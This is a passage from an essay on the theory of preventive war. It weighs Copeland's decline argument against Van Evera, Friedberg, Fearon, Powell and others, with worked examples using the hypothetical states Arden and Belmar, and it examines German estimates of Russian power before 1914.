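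Leaders can also err by acting in haste. In 1755 Britain and France were negotiating over the Ohio Valley, and French leaders were just discovering that the dispute rested largely on false intelligence. But France feared war, so it rushed troops to North America in warships stripped of their guns, to get them there before the British navy could close the Atlantic. Britain found the disarmed fleet too tempting a target and attacked it, which ended the talks.

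Fear of a preventive war can also make the intended victim move first. General Yanushkevich, the Russian chief of staff in 1914, later explained that Russia mobilized early because its leaders knew Germany wanted a war before the Russian arms programme was complete in 1917. Germany's fear of Russian growth thus helped cause the mobilization, which Germany then treated as a reason for war.

A declining state may also take bigger risks without wanting war. Governments use what Van Evera calls the touchstone argument to justify this. On 1 July 1914 the German publicist Viktor Naumann told an Austrian official that a strike on Serbia would show whether Russia meant war. The argument is that if Russia fought now, it would have fought later anyway, so Germany would have lost nothing by finding out early. This is a bad test because Russia might fight in response to the attack on its client, which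 would reveal very little about what it would do in 1917 if left alone.

Even a peaceful shift in power may leave the two states in dispute. The stronger state now expects privileges to match its strength, while the weaker one fears that each concession will lead to another demand.

Van Evera thinks windows are less dangerous when the declining state can find allies or build up its own forces, and when the two states have little to fight about. He thinks these conditions are rare, so his view is closer to Copeland's than one might expect from a critic.

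He tested the theory on Japan, Nazi Germany and the United States in the early Cold War. Those tests concern how governments behave once they believe a window exists, whether or not it does.

### Why a small shift can look fatal

The size of a window depends on how far the balance of forces moves and on how easily one state can conquer another. Van Evera gives the example of a state that goes from half its rival's strength to twice that strength. If an attacker can win with less than a two-to-one advantage, the change reverses which state can conquer the other. If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, neither state can conquer the other before or after the change, so there is no window even though the ratio has changed fourfold.

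The same point applies to Arden and Belmar. Suppose Arden's strength stays at 100 while Belmar starts at 80 and gains 8 a year.

| Strength an attacker needs | Arden could conquer Belmar | Belmar could conquer Arden |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times the defender's | For about the first five months | From year 5 |
| 3 times the defender's | Never | From the middle of year 28 |

A chancellor who believes that 1.2 times is enough will think she has five months to attack and five years before Belmar could defeat her country. If the real requirement is three times, an attack now would fail, and she has more than 27 years to find allies or build forts. She could make this mistake even if all her figures for Belmar's growth were right.

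Copeland assumes that leaders count soldiers, factories and population, and that their fear follows from the count. Van Evera's most serious challenge to him is that the count means little unless one knows what it takes to conquer a country, and leaders have often been badly wrong about that. He concludes that many wars result from leaders' beliefs about the distribution of power, and rather few from the actual distribution.

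Van Evera's main example is Europe before the First World War. *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984) argues that soldiers and politicians came to believe in the attacker's advantage just as machine guns, barbed wire, better rifles and railways were making defence stronger. They largely ignored the evidence they had seen in the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War.

Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, wrongly argued that better guns must help the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference becomes 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the larger force would have the same advantage if it were defending. Foch also left out that the defenders are in a trench and the attackers have to cross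 open ground to reach them.

Such beliefs made leaders fear delays of days as well as years. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned ministers in 1914 that France would lose fifteen to twenty kilometres of territory for each day it delayed mobilizing. Van Evera thinks a general who understood the strength of defence might have said one and a half to two kilometres, and the government could then have negotiated for longer.

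Many Germans also believed that weaker states tend to join a powerful state instead of uniting against it. Bethmann hoped that German strength would persuade Britain to give up the balance of power. This belief would give a leader a second reason to dread decline, since falling behind Russia would also mean losing potential allies. Copeland assumes roughly the opposite about a multipolar system.

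The German generals don't entirely fit Van Evera's account. Moltke expected a long and exhausting war, so he cannot simply have believed that attackers win quickly. Van Evera does note that some officers accepted the strength of defence on the battlefield and still thought a country should fight its wars by attacking. Conquest is also sometimes easy. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, and a French leader who worried in the mid-1930s about a coming shift in power would have had good reason to.

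### What the failures prove

Van Evera counts nine major wars since 1756 that plausibly came from windows, real or imagined. He bases his claim that most windows are illusions on how preventive wars turned out.

| Preventive attack did badly | Preventive attack paid |
|---|---|
| France 1792 and 1870 | Japan 1904 |
| United States 1812 | Israel 1967 |
| Confederacy 1861 | United States against Iraq 1991 |
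| Germany 1914, 1939, 1940 and 1941 | |
| Japan 1941 | |
| Israel 1956 | |

The record of ten failures and three successes shows that war usually went badly for governments that thought they had to fight, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudged their decline. Van Evera says the windows were nonexistent "or too small to exploit with success", and believing in a nonexistent window is a different mistake from overestimating a real one. He calls Germany's window in 1914 unreal, which means that German leaders were wrong about the danger. He calls Japan's window in 1941 large, though not large enough to make war worthwhile. By his account, Japanese leaders were right that their position was about to get much worse but wrong about what a war would do for them.

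Some of the table's classifications are also debatable. Levy uses Israel's 1967 attack as his example of preemption, and without that case Van Evera is left with two successes. Like Copeland's list of wars, the table omits governments that saw a window but did not go to war.

Van Evera does not explain in this part of the book why leaders would exaggerate, and he ends his chapter on windows by calling the cause of these false beliefs an important puzzle. Until somebody solves it, his theory does little to help us decide whether a particular government is one of the exceptions.

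### Everyone's favoured year

In 1870, France and Prussia may each have believed that the other was gaining on it. Van Evera adds that the French war minister wanted war before Prussia improved its rifles and copied the *mitrailleuse*, an early French machine gun.

Jack Snyder, a political scientist at Columbia, argues in *Better Now Than Later* (2014) that all the great powers of continental Europe saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. He regards this as a paradox and a problem for the bargaining theory of war, in which a shift in power gives one side a reason to hurry and the other a reason to wait. According to the summary in SIWPS's *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, he argues that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations. Snyder and Levy debated the argument in *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (2015).

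If Snyder is right that governments on both sides thought time was against them, they could not all have been correct in the simplest sense, that delay would lower their chances of winning. If a war must have a winner, Germany's chances and its enemies' chances add up to 100 percent in both 1914 and 1917, so delay could not reduce both. Copeland would dispute Snyder's claim, since he holds that only the Germans thought time was against them.

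Austria is the easiest case to reconcile, because it was Germany's ally and both could have been declining. Austria feared Serbia, which had almost doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars.

France and Germany are a harder case. French leaders worried about having to fight without Russia, while German leaders worried about fighting both France and Russia once Russia had finished arming. Suppose that Germany has a 50 percent chance of winning in 1914. In 1917 its chance would be 30 percent if Russia fought and 80 percent if Russia stayed out. If Russia is 60 percent likely to fight, Germany's overall chance in 1917 is also 50 percent (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80). Delay hurts Germany and helps France if Russia is more likely than that to fight, and does the reverse if Russia is less likely to, so there is no probability at which delay hurts both.

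Germany and France might still both sensibly prefer war in 1914. If they wait, Germany risks fighting with a 30 percent chance of victory and France with a 20 percent chance. A government that cares more about avoiding its worst case than about its average odds would rather fight now at even odds. Each side could then be right that waiting was dangerous, but that is a weaker claim than that its power was declining.

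Some of the remaining conflict disappears because the two countries' fears covered different time spans. Russia was gaining on Germany over years, so its leaders had reason to prefer a war in 1917. But once they thought war was certain, they wanted to mobilize before Germany did, and a few days mattered. Germany could therefore be losing ground over three years even while Russia feared falling behind within two weeks. Van Evera does find that Russian leaders made a plain mistake in thinking they could mobilize without Germany noticing straight away.

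The generals' shared confidence is better evidence of misjudgement than the politicians' shared fear. The French and German armies each planned to win by attacking the other. If attacking gave a large advantage, the faster army would gain it, so only one of the plans could succeed. If defence was stronger, both plans were bad.

### British estimates from 1895 to 1905

In *The Weary Titan* (1988), Aaron Friedberg asked how a government finds out that it is declining. He studied Britain between 1895 and 1905, when it still had the largest navy and empire but American and German steelmakers had already overtaken British ones.

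He compared two models. In the calculative model, officials continuously track their own country's power and that of its rivals, and update their beliefs as the figures change. Copeland's theory requires something like this model. In the perceptual model, officials keep an old picture of the world for years, explaining away whatever doesn't fit, until a war or crisis forces them to replace it suddenly.

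Friedberg found neither model working cleanly, and the four kinds of power he looked at came out differently.

British politicians argued publicly about whether the country's economic power was declining, and they never agreed. The government had no regular estimate of national income, so they relied mostly on import and export figures. Joseph Chamberlain, who resigned as colonial secretary in 1903 to campaign for tariffs, pointed to weak exports as a sign of decline. Free traders replied that the country was richer than ever. Both could have been right, since Chamberlain was comparing Britain with its rivals and his opponents were describing absolute growth. Voters rejected tariffs in 1906.

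Treasury officials, by contrast, were quick to see danger. Spending rose through the 1890s, and the Boer War of 1899 to 1902 added enormously to it. The officials concluded that Britain was close to the limit of what it could raise in taxes. Friedberg thinks they mistook a political limit for an economic one, and later governments did raise far more.

The Admiralty erred in the other direction. It judged itself by the two-power standard, under which the British fleet had to match the next two largest combined, and in practice this meant counting battleships against France and Russia. Britain was keeping up by that count. But the United States and Japan were building modern fleets, and Britain could no longer control the waters near either of them. Britain stopped measuring itself against the American navy and in 1902 made an alliance with Japan. These were reasonable steps, and ministers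 could take them without quite admitting that Britain had given up naval supremacy across much of the world.

The army had to judge whether it could defend India. Russia was building railways towards Afghanistan, and military planners kept raising their estimates of the reinforcements India would need, until the estimates exceeded what a volunteer army could supply. Ministers distrusted them but had no better ones. The ministers escaped the problem largely because Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

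Friedberg attributes much of the change in British thinking to individual officials and politicians who saw a shift early and argued inside the government that it was happening. Others listened to them after a shock such as the Boer War. Nobody regularly combined the four assessments, so Britain had no single estimate of its decline that could be right or wrong.

This fits Copeland's theory badly, but it covers only one government over one decade. Britain had no proper army general staff until 1904, while Germany's was famous for its thoroughness, so the Germans may have been better at judging decline.

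### German estimates from 1871 to 1914

Tessman, Peltier and Higgins, in *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, tried to measure what German leaders believed. They began by calculating the shares of six European powers for each year from 1871 to 1914, using the Composite Indicator of National Capability, a standard index based on each state's share of population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending. Britain's share fell from a peak of 38 percent in 1876 to 22 percent in 1913, while Germany's rose from a low of 16 percent in 1877 to 28 percent in 1913.

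They then adjusted these figures to allow for how people absorb news. Psychologists have found that people usually revise an estimate too little when they get new information, and that they accept good news more readily than bad. People also revise their opinions of themselves more often than their opinions of others. So in an ordinary year the perceived score is a weighted average of last year's perceived score and this year's real one, and the weights depend on whose power has changed and in which direction. The last two columns below show how these rules would treat a single change of ten percentage points.

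| Change in real share | Weight on new figure | Perceived share after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany rises from 20 to 30 | 50% | 25.0 | 30.0 |
| Germany falls from 30 to 20 | 10% | 29.0 | 23.5 |
| A rival falls from 30 to 20 | 10% | 29.0 | 23.5 |
| A rival rises from 20 to 30 | 2% | 20.2 | 21.8 |

These rules make leaders complacent. After ten years they would have noticed less than a fifth of the rival's rise. Van Evera argues nearly the opposite, that leaders are too quick to see a threat.

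But when a state fights a large war or changes its form of government, Tessman and colleagues replace its old perceived score with its current real one. If the state loses to a weaker opponent, they also discount its military strength. For example, if the winner had 60 soldiers at its wartime peak for every 100 on the losing side, every 100 soldiers in the loser's army count as 60 for four years after the war. The discount then fades over two years and is gone by the seventh year.

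To find out whether the adjusted scores matched real opinions, Tessman and colleagues read a four-volume English selection of German diplomatic documents and collected the references to power. They focused on where the adjusted and unadjusted scores disagree. Germany caught up with Britain in about 1903 or 1904 on the unadjusted index, but seven or eight years later on the adjusted one. The two indexes also differ for Russia after its defeat by Japan. Russia's adjusted score collapses and then climbs steeply around 1911, which matches a swing in opinion that William Wohlforth had already described.

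| References in the documents, 1904–1913 | Fit the adjusted scores | Ambiguous | Do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| British power (52) | 41 | 7 | 4 |
| Russian power (18) | 13 | 3 | 2 |

That is a good score, but it may not show that German leaders misjudged Britain, because many of the quoted remarks are about ships. Bernhard von Bülow, then chancellor, said correctly in late 1904 that Britain was so superior at sea that no thinking person would mention a German attack. The index has no separate measure of naval power, so a German could have accepted all its numbers and still have thought Britain far stronger at sea, where it mattered. The apparent eight-year lag may partly reflect the difference between naval power and the power the index measures.

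The Russian result has a different weakness. The war with Japan ended in 1905, so the model's discount on Russia's army expires between 1910 and 1912. A sharp recovery would appear in those years even if the army had not changed. Tessman and colleagues admit that their weights are partly subjective, but report that quite different weights give similar scores. The documents do support a recovery in German opinion of Russia, but they contain only eighteen references to Russia, and the same three people designed the model and judged the quotations.

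With those reservations, the study suggests that German leaders were not much better than British ones at keeping their estimates up to date. It also suggests how updating an estimate too slowly can lead to panic. Leaders who underrate a neighbour for several years and then correct the mistake all at once will feel that the neighbour has suddenly become much stronger. If they expect it to keep growing at that speed, they will predict a much deeper decline for their own country than the real figures support.

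### How much accuracy does Copeland need?

Copeland could accept nearly all of this and reply that it concerns details. Russia had far more people and land than Germany and was industrializing, and a government did not need a precise index to see that Russia's relative power would grow. The documents that Tessman and colleagues collected support this reply. In 1908 the shipping magnate Albert Ballin thought Germany should avoid a clash with Britain because time favored Germany. A few years later German leaders thought time favored Russia over Germany. The same government saw one rival falling behind and another catching up, and it was right about the direction both times. Leaders who were prone to alarm would probably have felt threatened by both. Tessman and colleagues take their Russian result as support for the view that Germany fought a preventive war.

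He could add that leaders have every reason to judge their decline correctly. Misjudging a rival army may lose them the country, which is far worse than the money a ministry loses by misjudging the price of wheat. Governments pay for attachés, spies and general staffs because they know the danger.

High stakes alone don't make leaders good forecasters, though. People learn to forecast well when they make many forecasts and soon find out which were wrong, and a chancellor may have to forecast deep decline only once in a career. Expertise may not help either. Tessman and colleagues cite research in which an arbitrary starting figure swayed experienced judges and estate agents much as it did amateurs. They also cite evidence that people become more overconfident as a judgement gets harder.

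Details also matter more to Copeland's theory than the reply suggests. German leaders could make the first of the five judgements correctly by knowing that Russia was growing. They still had to judge how far Russia would get ahead, whether Germany could do anything about it, and whether a stronger Russia could actually conquer Germany. Van Evera's objection concerns the last of these, and accurate information about Russian steel would not answer it.

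Timing is also a detail, and Copeland's theory depends on it, because the theory explains why a state attacks in one year and not another by where the state stands in its decline. If German leaders were seven or eight years late in noticing that they had caught up with Britain, that is a modest error over a period of forty-four years. But Moltke told Jagow in 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. An error half as large about Russia would have been longer than the time he thought Germany had left to act.

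## Why a rational war does not require a correct forecast

Even if leaders often misjudge how fast and how far their countries will fall behind, the wars they start out of that fear are not necessarily foolish. A government can also think carefully before attacking and still be wrong about the danger. Someone who defends a preventive war may be claiming that the fear was accurate, that it was reasonable on the evidence, or that war was the best response to it, and each of these claims can be true without the others.

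Jervis's two standards separate accuracy from reasonableness, but neither applies to the decision to go to war. Arden's chancellor might be right about Belmar, for good reasons, and still be wrong to attack, because her army would lose.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two states that dispute $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose one state would win with probability p, and fighting costs it a and its opponent b, measured as fractions of the disputed sum. Both then gain from any deal that gives the first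 state a share between p − a and p + b.

To explain a war, one has to show that a state expected to do well out of it and also why the two sides didn't settle. Fearon complains that most accounts of preventive war don't explain the failure to settle. A rising state gains by waiting, so it should be willing to make concessions now, and promise more for later, until its neighbour prefers peace.

The commitment problem can prevent a deal that both states would prefer to war. The declining state would suffer most of its losses in the future, when the rising state will be strong enough to break its word and no court can stop it. Both governments can see this in advance. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

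In this account, the declining state doesn't have to expect an attack. According to Fearon, it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is American policy after Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia too, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it considerable bargaining power over a country that depended on oil.

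This is a better answer than Copeland's to Schuker's complaint about hypothetical threats. Copeland falls back on uncertainty about what a much stronger neighbour would want, and Fearon needs no uncertainty at all. Belmar's ministers may want nothing except lower tariffs, and everyone in Arden may know it, but the stronger Belmar becomes, the lower the tariffs Arden will have to accept. (Whether tariffs are worth a war is another matter.)

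In Fearon's model, both governments know exactly what the present balance of power is and how it will shift. He assumes this to show that war can break out without anyone making a mistake, so the model doesn't show that leaders who actually went to war had forecast correctly. As in Copeland's theory, a false forecast would lead to the same attack as a correct one. This also makes the argument hard to test with statistics. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test needs a measure of what leaders expected, which figures for states' actual power don't provide.

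Fearon thinks a rising state can sometimes avert a preventive war by giving away part of whatever is making it stronger. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too, and he interprets this custom of "compensation" as a way to remove their motive for such a war.

### A war over two periods

A small example shows how much of a forecast has to be right for war to be the better choice. Arden and Belmar dispute a province worth 1 to whoever holds it now and another 1 to whoever holds it later. If they fight now, the winner keeps it for both periods. Arden has a 0.7 chance of winning now but would have only a 0.3 chance later. Suppose at first that war does no damage.

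War now gives Arden a 0.7 chance of getting 2, which is worth 1.4.

If Arden waits, the most Belmar can give it now is the whole province, which is worth 1. Belmar can promise any division of the province later, but Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much of such a promise Arden can believe. No state will accept less than it could get by fighting. Belmar will by then have a 0.7 chance of winning, so it will insist on 0.7 and leave Arden with 0.3, which is what Arden could expect from fighting then. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.3 to Arden, less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

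| What Arden does | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fights now | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Waits, with a later chance of 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Waits, with a later chance of 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Waits, with a later chance of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

If Arden waits, it gets the province for certain now instead of a 0.7 chance of it, a gain of 0.3. But it loses 0.4 later, when its share drops from 0.7 to 0.3. War is better than waiting if the fall in Arden's chance of winning is larger than its present chance of losing. If p is its chance of winning now and q its chance later, the condition is p − q > 1 − p, or 2p > 1 + q.

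Now suppose the chancellor expects 0.3 but the true figure is 0.5. She is right that Arden is declining, and a fall of 0.2 is not trivial, but she overestimates the decline enough to start a war worth 1.4 when peace would have been worth 1.5. Copeland's reply that everyone could see Russia growing doesn't address errors about the size of a decline.

She may instead be unsure whether any fall is coming. Suppose she has confidence c that Arden's chance will drop to 0.3, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.7. Her expected later chance is 0.3c + 0.7(1 − c), or 0.7 − 0.4c, so peace is worth up to 1.7 − 0.4c. War is worth 1.4, which is more than that maximum only if c is above 0.75.

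A chancellor who is 70 percent sure of decline should therefore wait, even though her fear is probably accurate. At 80 percent she should attack. If the 80 percent estimate is sound, one time in five her forecast will be wrong and she will have fought to prevent a decline that was never coming. Even then, her fear was reasonable and attacking was the best decision given what she knew.

The decision is even more sensitive to errors about the present. A war now settles both periods, so Arden's chance of winning it counts twice, and an error of 0.05 in that chance matters as much as an error of 0.1 in the chance of winning later. If the chance today is actually 0.6, war is worth only 1.2 and Arden should wait, even if the chancellor is exactly right about Belmar's rise. There is some reason to expect leaders to misjudge their present chances. Fearon argues that rational leaders would lower their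 estimate of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, since the refusal suggests that the opponent is stronger than they thought, but he knows of no clear case of leaders reasoning this way in any international crisis.

### Costs, time and speed

War destroys value, and even a small loss can change Arden's decision. Suppose fighting permanently destroys 5 percent of the province's value. Fighting now would then be worth 1.33 to Arden. Belmar would also lose by fighting later, so it can credibly promise Arden a little more, which makes peace worth up to 1.335 to Arden.

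A longer future, by contrast, means that a smaller decline is enough to make war rational. Belmar can prevent war through concessions only while Arden is still strong, and the more periods of weakness follow, the less that first concession makes up for Arden's later losses. The table shows how far Arden's chance of winning must fall from 0.7 for war to be its better choice, if the whole fall comes after the first period.

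| Later periods of weakness | Fall needed if war is free | Fall needed if war destroys 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

If the future has no end and governments are very patient, the fall needed to make war rational under Powell's formula is d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys, or about 0.11 for a war that destroys 10 percent. A government that thinks its weakness will be permanent may therefore reasonably fight over a much smaller shift than one that expects to recover.

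The speed of decline also matters. Powell's general result is that war follows when power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side has received what it could secure by force. In the bottom row of the table, eleven units are at stake and war destroys a tenth of everything. War now is worth 6.9 to Arden (0.7 × 11 × 0.9). If Arden's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.3 in one step, Belmar will be able to claim 6.3 in the next period (0.7 × 10 × 0.9). That leaves Arden with at most 4.7, so it attacks. If the chance drops by 0.04 each period, Belmar can never claim more than about 3.1, because few units remain to fight over by the time it is strong. Peace could then give Arden as much as 7.9.

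The same total decline leads to war if it is sudden but can end peacefully if it is gradual. Leaders who notice a gradual decline late may therefore think they have a reason for war when they don't.

Arden's prospects also depend on how much Belmar can concede. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land, but Fearon notes that nationalism has made this much harder for modern leaders. If Belmar's voters would let it concede only 0.8 of the province in the first period of the original example, a fall of just 0.1 in Arden's chance of winning would be enough to make war worthwhile for Arden. The example also assumes that Arden can't find allies or build forts, and that a defeated Belmar never recovers. Changing any of these assumptions would make war less attractive. An alliance that raised Arden's later chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.5 would be better than fighting unless Arden had to give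 up more than 0.1 to get it.

Powell adds a reason for war that doesn't depend on decline. Deterring an attack may require a state to pay for large forces year after year, and the total may exceed the expected cost of fighting one war to remove the threat. A leader who chose war under those conditions could be entirely wrong about her country's decline and still have chosen the best policy.

The example also assumes that the two states want incompatible things. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether they do. If Arden responds to every friendly gesture with complete trust, a hostile Belmar has good reason to fake friendliness until it is strong. If Arden keeps up some limited containment, Belmar gains less by faking, so Arden can learn more from its friendly behaviour. In the model, these signals are informative enough to prevent war even when the shift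 in power is large. Preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the rising one's goals conflict with its own, which poses a problem for Copeland's argument from uncertainty.

### Arming in secret

So far Belmar has grown stronger without choosing to, as a country does when its population and industry expand. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a government can decide not to make.

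If Arden can see everything Belmar does, there should be no war. Belmar knows that if it started a new weapons programme, Arden would attack before the weapons were ready, so it doesn't start one. The political scientist David Lake, discussing the model on the blog Duck of Minerva, stresses the delay between when a state invests and when it becomes stronger, because the other state can strike during that time.

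If Belmar can hide the programme, it may be tempted to finish the weapons in secret and present Arden with the result. Arden knows this, and if it always waited for proof, Belmar would have even more reason to try. So Arden may attack on suspicion. With the figures from the two-period example, it would attack once it was more than 75 percent sure that Belmar was arming, and nearly a quarter of attacks launched just above that threshold would hit a country that wasn't. Debs and Monteiro illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and argue against Lake that one can explain the invasion without supposing that either government was irrational.

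A leader who calls decline inevitable because a rival might arm overlooks that the threat of attack can prevent arming that would be visible. Inspections that make arming visible may therefore help the declining state more than a war would. Threats are unlikely to stop a rival's population and industry from growing, but that growth is usually slow and easy to see. If Debs and Monteiro are right, the shifts fast enough to justify war in Powell's model are mostly ones that a government can hide, and leaders are especially likely to misjudge those.

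### Judging leaders by how they decided

In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato (2023) argue that leaders cannot work out the probability of events in international politics, so it makes little sense to judge a government's rationality by whether it chose the option with the highest expected value. They judge it instead by how the government reached its decision.

Their standard applies to both leaders and states, and it disregards how a policy turns out. A leader is rational if he or she relies on a credible theory of how the world works. Gluck (2023) explains in *What Makes a State Rational?* that such a theory has realistic assumptions, a consistent account of cause and effect, and supporting evidence. A state is rational if its policymakers rely on such theories and also bring their views together through open debate. They may agree from the start, persuade one another, or leave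 the choice to a leader, but nobody may lie, silence others or withhold information.

Mearsheimer and Rosato conclude that most states are rational most of the time. They examine ten decisions that other scholars often call irrational, including Germany's decision in July 1914 and Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor, and judge all ten rational. They also find four other decisions that were not rational.

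Even if they are right about all ten, their verdict would not show that German or Japanese leaders forecast their decline correctly, since a credible theory can lead to a false prediction. Nor would it show that war was their best response. The theory that a stronger Belmar will demand more is equally credible whether Arden's later chance is 0.5 or 0.3, but war is the better choice in only one of those cases. Gluck makes a related point when he argues that governments cannot do without probability. The United States is right to spend more on preventing terrorism than on preparing for a British landing in Massachusetts, because terrorism is more likely.

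It is also unclear who decides which theories are credible. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Realism meets reality*, the book's list of non-credible theories includes the racial theories of a century ago, which everyone now condemns, but also several current academic theories, such as neoclassical realism and nuclear coercion theory. *How Political Psychologists Think* (2024) finds conceptual problems in tying rationality to credible theories, and says the book claims more than its evidence supports.

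The most serious objection is that the standard cannot separate real deliberation inside government from a performance of it. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, raises it in *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with Mearsheimer and Rosato that followed her review of their book. Mearsheimer and Rosato regard Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 as rational and deliberated. Three days before the invasion, Vladimir Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Yarhi-Milo asks what constrained debate would look like if that counts as open debate. She accepts that some cases are clear, such as those in which a leader openly shuts discussion down, but most fall in between, and in those it is very hard to prove that debate was not free.

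Mearsheimer and Rosato can answer that the four failures they found show that states can fail their test. The claim that genuine debate removes bias is harder for them to defend. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), by the Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues, reports large group experiments on biases that make people more hawkish. One of these biases is a taste for risk when people face a loss, as leaders of a declining power see themselves doing. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. In a later experiment that Kertzer also worked on, groups started with higher estimates of an opponent's resolve than individuals did and changed them less in response to new information.

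Mearsheimer and Rosato distrust such experiments because people answering questions for a small reward have much less at stake than leaders deciding on war. That concern is fair, but it doesn't apply to a 2024 study by Kertzer, Tyler Jost and others, which examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. It found that presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the debate, even after accounting for the president's own leanings. Two cabinets could therefore openly debate the same figures on a rival's growth, and only one of them might decide to fight.

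## Germany in 1914 and the forecast of Russian power

In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, warned the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, that Russia would finish arming in two or three years. He said Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but by then they would be so strong that he did not know how to deal with them. He saw no alternative to a preventive war and asked Jagow to steer policy towards one. That month he also told his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that Germany could not compete with Russia in numbers and that waiting would lower its chances.

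Both remarks appear in Roads to the Great War's *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (2021), an extract from a study by political scientist William Wohlforth. Most predictions of decline are too vague to check, but Moltke gave a date, so we can ask whether Russia would have finished arming by 1916 or 1917 and how much difference that would have made.

Moltke said little about what Russia would do with its new army, but Jagow addressed the question in a letter of 18 July to Prince Karl Max Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, which Schuker summarizes in the debate among Jervis and colleagues. Jagow conceded that France and Britain did not want war, that Russia was not ready for one, and that the present Russian government was peace-loving and halfway friendly to Germany. But he warned that governments change, and he thought the Slavs were growing steadily more hostile. He predicted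 that in a few years Russia would have its army, its strategic railways and a Baltic fleet, and would then overturn the balance of power and stifle Germany, while Austria-Hungary would be too feeble to help. Jagow wrote that he did not wish for a preventive war, but that Germany must not recoil if the opportunity came.

Moltke and Jagow between them made all five judgements that a fear of decline involves. Historians can agree that German leaders believed these judgements even if they disagree about whether those leaders planned a general war or only risked one.

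### Six years of German estimates

Until 1914 German officials mostly dismissed the Russian army. Wohlforth's *The Perception of Power* (1987) traces their opinions and those of other governments through attachés' reports, embassy dispatches and general staff papers. Two decades of statistical work on the balance of power had produced contradictory findings about war, and Wohlforth wanted to know how powerful Russia seemed to leaders at the time.

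| When | Russia's present strength, in German eyes | What would come next |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–09 | Too unprepared and too weak at home to risk war | Moltke: such a good chance for war is unlikely to return |
| 1912 | Behind in reorganizing and equipping its army | Moltke: war is unavoidable, "the sooner the better" |
| October 1913 | No cause for worry, according to the Kaiser | Russia cannot fight for six years and fears revolution |
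| May 1914 | With its allies, roughly equal to Germany (Moltke) | Russia will be ready in two or three years |

German views of Russia's present strength changed less than the bottom row suggests. Wohlforth finds that most officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army in 1914. Moltke and other military leaders had grown pessimistic about the future because Russia's finances seemed strong, its economy was growing, and it had adopted a four-year rearmament plan, the Great Programme. German naval planners also expected huge increases in the Russian fleet.

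For some years these low estimates led to correct predictions. When Austria annexed Bosnia-Herzegovina in 1908, German leaders expected Russia to give way, and it did. It gave way again at the end of 1912, when the great powers drew the borders of Albania. In July 1914 many German leaders hoped for the same result, but Russia did not give way, partly because it had already done so twice. As Schuker tells it, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, reasoned that a third surrender in five years would destroy Russia's standing in the Balkans. He told the cabinet that other states would think Russia decadent and challenge it again if it gave way.

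The Kaiser's figure of six years was hearsay. The tsar had supposedly said in March 1913 that war was impossible for that long. A German from the Baltic provinces repeated this to the Kaiser, who repeated it to the Austrian foreign minister. By that estimate, Russia would be ready in 1919. Seven months after the Kaiser spoke to the foreign minister, Moltke's deadline was two or three years earlier. The Great Programme was a fair reason to bring the date forward, but the Kaiser and his chief general were still strikingly far apart on the most important number.

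Moltke's advice hardly varied. He thought 1909 was an unusually good moment for war, and in both 1912 and 1914 he wanted one soon. He had a point, since Germany's lead over Russia did shrink in those years. But because he recommended war whatever the forecast, his advice gave the government little help in telling a dangerous year from a safe one.

Leaders' views of Russian power also differed greatly from statistical indexes. According to one study based on standard indicators, the great powers were in equilibrium in 1905, and by 1910 the balance had tipped towards Russia and its partners. Wohlforth objects that people at the time saw the greatest imbalance in 1905, when Russia was losing to Japan, and thought equilibrium was only starting to return in 1910. Another index gives Russia 18 percent of world power at the outbreak of war. To get closer to what contemporaries believed, Wohlforth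 tries lowering Russia's share to 10 percent and giving the difference to Germany, though he admits any such figure is somewhat arbitrary.

Contemporaries' judgments seem more sensible than the indexes here, because a count of soldiers and steel does not reflect an army's recent defeat in war. Historians should therefore hesitate to conclude that German leaders were wrong just because their judgments differed from an index.

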